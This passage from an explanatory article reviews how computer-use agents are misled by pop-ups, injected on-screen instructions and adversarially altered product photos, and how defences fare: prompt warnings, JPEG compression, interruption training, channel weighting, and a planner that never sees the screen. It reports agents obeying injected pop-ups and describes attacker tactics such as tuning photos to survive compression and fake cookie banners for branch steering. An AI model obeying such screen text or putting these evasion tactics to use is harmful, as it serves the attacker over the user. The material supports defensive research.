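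Some sinks hold information that the model uses. In Gemma-4 models, removing the sinks changed the answers. Sinks can also form earlier, in the vision encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that these carry coarse information about the whole image and strongly affect the output, but *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reported that the language model makes little use of them.

An attention sink is an irrelevant patch that gets a large share of a model's attention whatever the task. Its attention scores resemble capture, but the sink is otherwise almost the opposite of pop-out, because the patch is usually dull and has little effect on the answer. The altered photos in the PRAC attack can't have been ordinary sinks, because they changed what agents chose.

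Attention sinks cause trouble when a program uses attention scores to decide where to zoom. When a model became uncertain, Zhang and colleagues had a program crop the region with the most attention and show it to the model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the target on one benchmark 78% of the time with the original scores and 10% of the time after they removed the sinks.

### Timing and recovery

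For people, whether something stands out depends partly on what they saw before. *Moving beyond instantaneous salience in the attention-capture debate*, a conference abstract by McDonald, Carson and Tay (2026), describes an experiment in which people saw a long series of displays with three blue vertical bars on each side. Occasionally, all the bars on one side were yellow or horizontal. With three bars of each kind, no single item stood out within the display. The changed bars still produced an N2pc, the brain signal that accompanies a shift of attention, even when participants didn't have to respond to them.

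An agent sees separate screenshots, so it gets no signal of movement or sudden appearance, though it can compare the latest screenshot with any earlier ones still in its context. This could in principle make it less vulnerable than a person to sudden changes, but it could also make it miss the clue that a pop-up wasn't part of the page a moment ago.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A person who glances at a distractor can look away before acting, so capture in the laboratory usually delays a response by a fraction of a second. An agent may take no visible step between processing a screenshot and clicking, so the first sign of capture may be a click that submits a form or starts a download. If the model has requested several actions in one turn, the agent may then type into the wrong page before the model has received a screenshot of it.

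Reasoning before each action gives a model a chance to correct itself. Anthropic found that its 4.6 models used fewer tokens in total with a little reasoning than with none, because they made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. Performance levelled off beyond a medium amount of reasoning, which the company explains by saying that most actions on a screen depend on seeing the right element rather than on logic. It says reasoning does help when something unexpected appears, such as a dialog box. These were ordinary tasks, so the results don't show how well reasoning protects against an attack. Wick also found that some models reason very little when left to decide for themselves.

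People also learn to ignore a distractor with practice, as Vatterott and Vecera found. An agent's model normally doesn't learn this way, because its weights stay fixed while it works. It can use a record of earlier steps, but unless the developer saves that record, the model starts the next task without any record of the pop-ups it has already encountered.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

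A person who reads "Click here to continue" in an advertisement understands the sentence but doesn't have to obey it. People find it hard not to read a word, as the Stroop task shows, but they can still consider who wrote an instruction and whether to follow it.

A model's attention formula has no term for who wrote the words. Models can learn to give the user's words more authority, but this can fail, as it did when agents followed the instructions in the pop-ups.

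Text can also influence a model without giving an instruction. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models questions answerable only from an image, then added a caption that didn't contain the answer. One question was about the colour of a flag in a painting, and the caption described the scene without mentioning the flag. Depending on the model, 3.4 to 13.6% of the answers that had been correct with the image alone became wrong when the caption was added.

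The caption's content contributed to this effect, since unrelated or scrambled text of the same length did less harm. In a harder set of questions, however, irrelevant images distracted five of the seven models from text more easily than irrelevant text distracted them from images. Models tended to be easier to disrupt on the kind of input they understood less well.

Attention scores may not show whether a model will obey an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a particular word. In cases where the model was strongly inclined to use the word, its attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it disobeyed.

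Pop-out has no counterpart to this failure of authority, because a distractor in the priority formula competes with the target without changing the person's goal. An on-screen instruction can change an agent's goal. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a document, and a message on the screen tells it to open the settings first. If the agent accepts the message, the settings icon becomes its target, and it can find the icon by an ordinary search even if the icon is small and grey. The visual search works correctly, but the agent is now serving whoever wrote the message instead of the user.

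## Which defences keep an agent on its task?

A developer can try to keep an agent on its task by changing the prompt, the image, the model's training, the weighting of its input or the software around it. None of these addresses every cause of failure. For example, a warning about on-screen instructions doesn't help against a photo that contains no instruction, and compressing an image leaves a pop-up readable.

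### Warnings in the prompt

The cheapest defence is a sentence in the system prompt. In the pop-up study, Zhang and colleagues first told the agents to ignore pop-ups. They then tried a longer warning, which also told the agents to ignore any instruction on the screen to click something. The figures are percentages of steps with a click on the pop-up:

| System prompt | Screenshot agent, OSWorld | Tagged agent, OSWorld | Tagged agent, VisualWebArena |
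|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Ignore pop-ups | 95.9 | 93.4 | 60.3 |
| Ignore pop-ups and instructions to click | 52.0 | 72.3 | 60.2 |

The short warning made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents couldn't tell a pop-up from the rest of the screen. That is plausible because the pop-up named the user's own task and looked like a button, so an agent could accept the warning without applying it to the pop-up.

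The longer warning, which describes what the box does instead of what it is, worked better on the desktop. This fits the earlier evidence that the written instruction caused many of the clicks. But the warning had no effect on the web tasks, and it could make an agent ignore useful instructions, such as a form's instruction to click a link to continue.

Repeating a warning at every step helped more, but the screenshot agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks. A small change to the pop-up's wording raised this to 44%, although the agent clicked the pop-up on only 10.4% of steps. The agent also completed only 8 to 10% of tasks (four or five of 50), compared with 18% (nine) when there were no pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on safety made the agent worse at planning and locating things on the screen.

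Labelling the pop-up itself as an advertisement cut the click rate from 93% to 67% for the screenshot agent and from 92% to 78% for the tagged desktop agent. A similar notice in the accessibility tree cut the tagged agent's rate to 77%, but deleting the pop-up's description from the tree cut it to 68%, so keeping hostile text away from the agent worked better than labelling it. Real advertising labels are often in small print, which may become unreadable when the screenshot is shrunk.

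#### Prompts against an altered photo

Seip and Hein tested two other prompts against PRAC, the attack that draws a model's attention to an altered product photo. The first sets out an instruction hierarchy, which tells the model to give the developer's instructions more authority than the user's, and the user's more than text from web pages. The second is a reflection prompt, which asks the model to reconsider whether its choice is really the best one visible. The table shows how often the agent chose the altered product:

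| Model | No defence | Instruction hierarchy | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 91.9% | 66.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| EvoCUA | 75.4% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

It isn't surprising that the hierarchy did little. It addresses obedience to injected text, and the altered photo contains no text to disobey.

Asking the model to reflect on its choice produced the largest drop, 26.7 percentage points for Qwen3-VL, but the model still chose the altered product more than three times as often as the original. The same photo is in view when the model reconsiders, so whatever influenced its first choice can influence the second. Part of the drop may come from the model changing its answer simply because it was asked again, which would happen with an ordinary product too.

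A filter that checks the agent's actions would have even less evidence of an attack, because buying any one of the five suitable pairs of shoes fulfils the user's request.

### Processing the image

If an attack depends on small pixel changes, disturbing the pixels may remove it. Seip and Hein tried noise, blur, a brightness change and JPEG, the common format that saves space by discarding fine detail. These are averages over the four models, with the prompt style that the researchers used to compute the attack:

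| Processing | Altered product chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Brightness lowered by 15 steps out of 255 | 85% |
| Random noise, standard deviation of 1 step | 85% |
| Random noise, standard deviation of 4 steps | 39% |
| Random noise, standard deviation of 8 steps | 23% |
| Mild blur | 65% |
| Stronger blur | 25% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 28% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 23% |

With the original photos, the same models chose the seller's product about 21% of the time, so JPEG compression at quality 75 removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

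Lowering the brightness barely weakened the attack, even though it moved colour values by almost twice as much as the attacker was allowed to. A uniform shift preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, which blur and compression smooth out, so the models were apparently responding to a fine pattern within the photo.

An attacker can prepare for compression. When Seip and Hein included an approximation of JPEG in their calculation, the compressed photos won 41% of the time instead of 23%. For Qwen3-VL, the rate rose from 22% to 53%.

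Even so, compression helped against an attacker who had prepared for it. Without compression, the attack raised the selection rate by about 66 percentage points over the original photos. With it, the increase was about 20 points, less than a third as large. But the attacker can also test many photos on a local copy of the model and upload only the best one.

Seip and Hein did not measure how well the agent worked on processed screens, so it is uncertain how much the processing would impair it. Blurring a whole screenshot could make small print unreadable, especially if the letters are only six pixels high. A shop could avoid this by compressing only the photos that sellers upload. Sellers could then download their own photos to see how the shop had processed them, and adjust the attack.

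Image processing such as compression defends only against hidden pixel changes. A decoy icon still looks like the target afterwards, and an agent can still read and obey a pop-up. An image generator could also clean the screenshot, but Seip and Hein say that nobody has tested this on interfaces and that it would slow every step too much to be practical.

### Training agents on interruptions

People learn to ignore a distractor with practice, so perhaps an agent can too. In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model for operating computers, on tasks with and without interruptions.

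ENVS is a way of collecting training examples. At each step, the model proposes several actions. If they differ substantially, the software copies the current state to other virtual machines and tries the most common alternatives there. An automatic check determines which runs completed the task, and ENVS trains the model to imitate only those, giving more weight to tasks the model rarely completes so that easy ones don't dominate.

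To test the result, Zhou and colleagues built OSWorld-Noisy, which adds interruptions to OSWorld's desktop tasks. Its 153 interruption generators are small programs that each produce one kind of disturbance. Forty-five imitate a person using another application, for example to take notes or browse folders. Another 99 produce notifications, dialogs, update messages and other background events. The remaining nine interfere with the window the agent is using, for example by shrinking or partly covering it.

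The researchers used 129 generators for training and kept 24 for testing. Each test task had one interruption, at the same moment for every model. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of eight attempts:

| Training | Ordinary tasks | Interrupted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ENVS without interruptions | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS with interruptions | 29.0% | 29.0% |
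| Reinforcement learning without interruptions | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with interruptions | 22.3% | 21.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on interrupted tasks came from ordinary training. Adding interruptions to the training raised the score from 28.3% to 29.0%, or two more tasks out of 300. In the reinforcement learning comparison, where the model learned from its own attempts as it made them, adding interruptions made the model worse.

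The scores also include 86 tasks that the models had practised. On the other 214, ENVS with interruptions raised the success rate under interruption from 1.9% to 5.1%, or from about 4 tasks to 11, so the agent still failed almost every unfamiliar task.

A side effect of training with interruptions looks more promising. On a test where the correct answer is sometimes that the requested item isn't on the screen, the original model scored 14.8%. It scored 1.9% after ENVS training without interruptions and 16.7% after ENVS training with them. An agent that always finds something to click may be easier to mislead with a decoy, so preserving the ability to report that an item is missing could help, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

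#### Is this learned suppression?

The test is in one way harder than Vatterott and Vecera's practice experiment with people, because it measures whether practice carries over to interruptions the agent has never seen.

But the results give little sign of learned suppression. A model that had never trained on interruptions did almost as well, and task success doesn't show whether an agent ignored a dialog, closed it, or followed it and recovered. A test modelled on human eye-movement studies would compare the agent's clicks on a conspicuous irrelevant item with its clicks on a plain one, before and after training.

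There was also no attacker. The interruptions couldn't type into the agent's window or affect the files the task depended on, and the agent could recover from each within a few actions. An attacker would have no reason to keep to these limits. The training therefore addresses ordinary distraction, and its effect on an agent's resistance to relevant decoys, altered photos and injected instructions is unknown.

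### Weighting the input before acting

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a small component that indicates which information matters at the current step. *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes FocusGUI, which does this for smartphone agents that receive sound and video as well as screenshots.

FocusGUI treats the screenshot, video, audio, action history and device state as separate channels. At each step it scores every channel against a summary of the whole situation and converts the scores into weights with softmax. The model still receives the complete screen, but before it writes its action, FocusGUI compresses the weighted result into 64 numbers and uses them to adjust the last four input vectors.

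Across four models, the share of steps with the right kind of action, such as a tap or a swipe, rose from 31% to 64%. The share with a completely correct action, including the right position or text, rose from 11% to 34%. By contrast, three existing methods that crop, search or simplify the screen lowered the share of completely correct actions by a relative 28%. Removing apparent clutter can evidently remove context that the agent needs, so defending an agent by cropping out distractions could make it less accurate.

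Separating and weighting the channels accounts for about 5 of the 28 percentage points that Qwen2.5-Omni gained. Its fully correct actions rose from 12.6% to 40.2%, but a version that trained the added component and used one combined channel, with nothing to weigh, reached 35.0%. Most of the remaining gain presumably comes from training on this kind of task.

In one example, the agent had to wait for the sound of an engine before tapping. The original model tapped too early, which the researchers attribute to visual salience, but the model with FocusGUI waited. This resembles the effect of a search goal in people, because FocusGUI gave relevance to the task more weight relative to appearance.

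FocusGUI is less like signal suppression, because nothing in its design singles out a bright icon and gives it less weight than the others. It sets how much weight the screenshot gets relative to the audio or the history. A target button and a decoy beside it are in the same screenshot, so giving the screenshot more weight may strengthen both. FocusGUI could help when the distraction and the useful evidence arrive through different channels.

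The main experiments use ordinary app tasks without an attacker. A test with an attacker would be useful because FocusGUI computes its summary of the situation from everything the agent receives, including whatever an attacker has placed on the screen. A hostile item might therefore influence the weights that should reduce its effect.

### Injection tests in system cards

Developers test their models against hostile screens before release and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 places the model between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety tests. It also reports the lowest (best) score to date on a prompt-injection benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan.

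A ranking like this shows which model did better, but a user needs to know how often an attack succeeds and how many attempts the attacker gets. As with the pop-ups, an attack that rarely works on a single attempt can become likely to work at least once over many attempts. The user also needs to know whether the developer tested the model alone or with the filters that protect it in a finished product.

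Refusing harmful requests from the user is a separate skill from resisting injection attacks, in which the user's request is harmless and the malicious instruction comes from the screen. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A model could be good at recognising such requests and still follow injected instructions, or the reverse.

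The June ranking also predates the newest models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors to models in that ranking.

### Planning without seeing the screen

A developer can assume that some attacks will fool the model and limit their effects, rather than trying to make the model resist every attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing the work between two models. The planner works from the user's request without seeing the screen, and the perception model that reads the screen can't change the plan.

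The planner has to write the whole plan in advance, including what to do if things turn out differently. For a shopping task, the plan might open a website, ask the perception model whether a cookie banner is visible, close the banner if so, and then ask where the search box is. An ordinary program carries out the plan, using the perception model's answers to choose branches and fill in click positions.

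This guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that only the planner determines which actions can occur, in what order and under what conditions. Suppose an attacker puts a message on the screen telling the agent to open the settings. The perception model may read the message and even treat it as an instruction, but the program can't open the settings if the plan has no step for doing so. The defence therefore addresses the failure of authority, in which an agent adopts a goal from the screen, and it works even if the perception model doesn't recognise the attack.

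#### What the protection costs

A planner that can't see the screens it plans for has to write long plans. The average plan had about 41 calls to other functions and 40 branches, and roughly half of a plan never ran because it covered situations that didn't arise. The agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. An alternative that consults the planner again at every step, while hiding what the screen says, used almost 30 times as many.

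Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improved a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures depend on giving the protected agent several attempts.

The 57% comes from 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. A user would need a way to recognise which attempt had worked.

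The 19% figure comes from comparing UI-TARS without protection, which succeeded on 24.4% of all tasks, with a protected version that succeeded on 29.0% within three attempts. Both rates include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. Counted the same way, the protected version succeeded on about 22% of tasks at the first attempt, slightly less than the unprotected version. This small loss is still a good result for a planner that works without seeing the screen.

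The planner mattered more than the perception model. On 60 tasks, three very different perception models all gave success rates of 65 to 68% within five attempts. Of nine planners compared on 17 of those tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12, while weaker planners often left out the branches needed for unexpected screens. Better planners should therefore reduce the loss in task performance that comes with this protection.

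#### How a wrong choice remains possible

The guarantee covers the structure of the plan but not the answers that fill it in. An attacker can still mislead the perception model into sending the agent down the wrong branch or giving it the wrong place to click. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

In their main example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The agent's plan includes closing any cookie banner, so when the perception model locates the fake one, the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan. The attack succeeds because the advertisement looks like something the agent is supposed to handle, just as the most effective decoys resembled their targets.

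The researchers tried two checks. The first compared the perception model's answer with the web page's code, which often labels advertisements as such. This stopped simple image advertisements but failed when the advertiser could change how the code described the banner. The second check added a second opinion from a different model. That model had difficulty telling fake cookie banners from real ones, and making it stricter caused more false alarms on harmless pages. An altered advertising image got past even a strict version. This check also raised the total cost to about 6.6 times that of an unprotected agent.

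This design adapts CaMeL, which was built for agents that use text-based tools. With those tools, a developer can also restrict the data that flows through a plan. For example, a rule might let an email tool send messages only to certain addresses. Such rules are hard to apply to clicks, because a click at the same position could close a banner or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tested the separation without these data rules.

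The remaining risk depends on the task. Nearly every web plan has a step for cookie banners, so one false answer from the perception model may be enough to redirect the agent. Misusing a plan to transfer money would take several false answers that fit the plan's particular steps. A user can also inspect a plan before it runs, which is impossible with an agent that decides each action after seeing the screen. But a step for closing a cookie banner doesn't show which object the perception model will mistake for one.

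The altered product photo would probably get past this defence too. If a user asks for a good pair of sports shoes, the plan has to let the perception model look at the products and pick one, and picking the altered one breaks no rule. If the user names an exact model, size and maximum price, the plan can check each of these before paying. The photo might still draw the perception model's attention, but the agent could reject the shoes if they failed a check.
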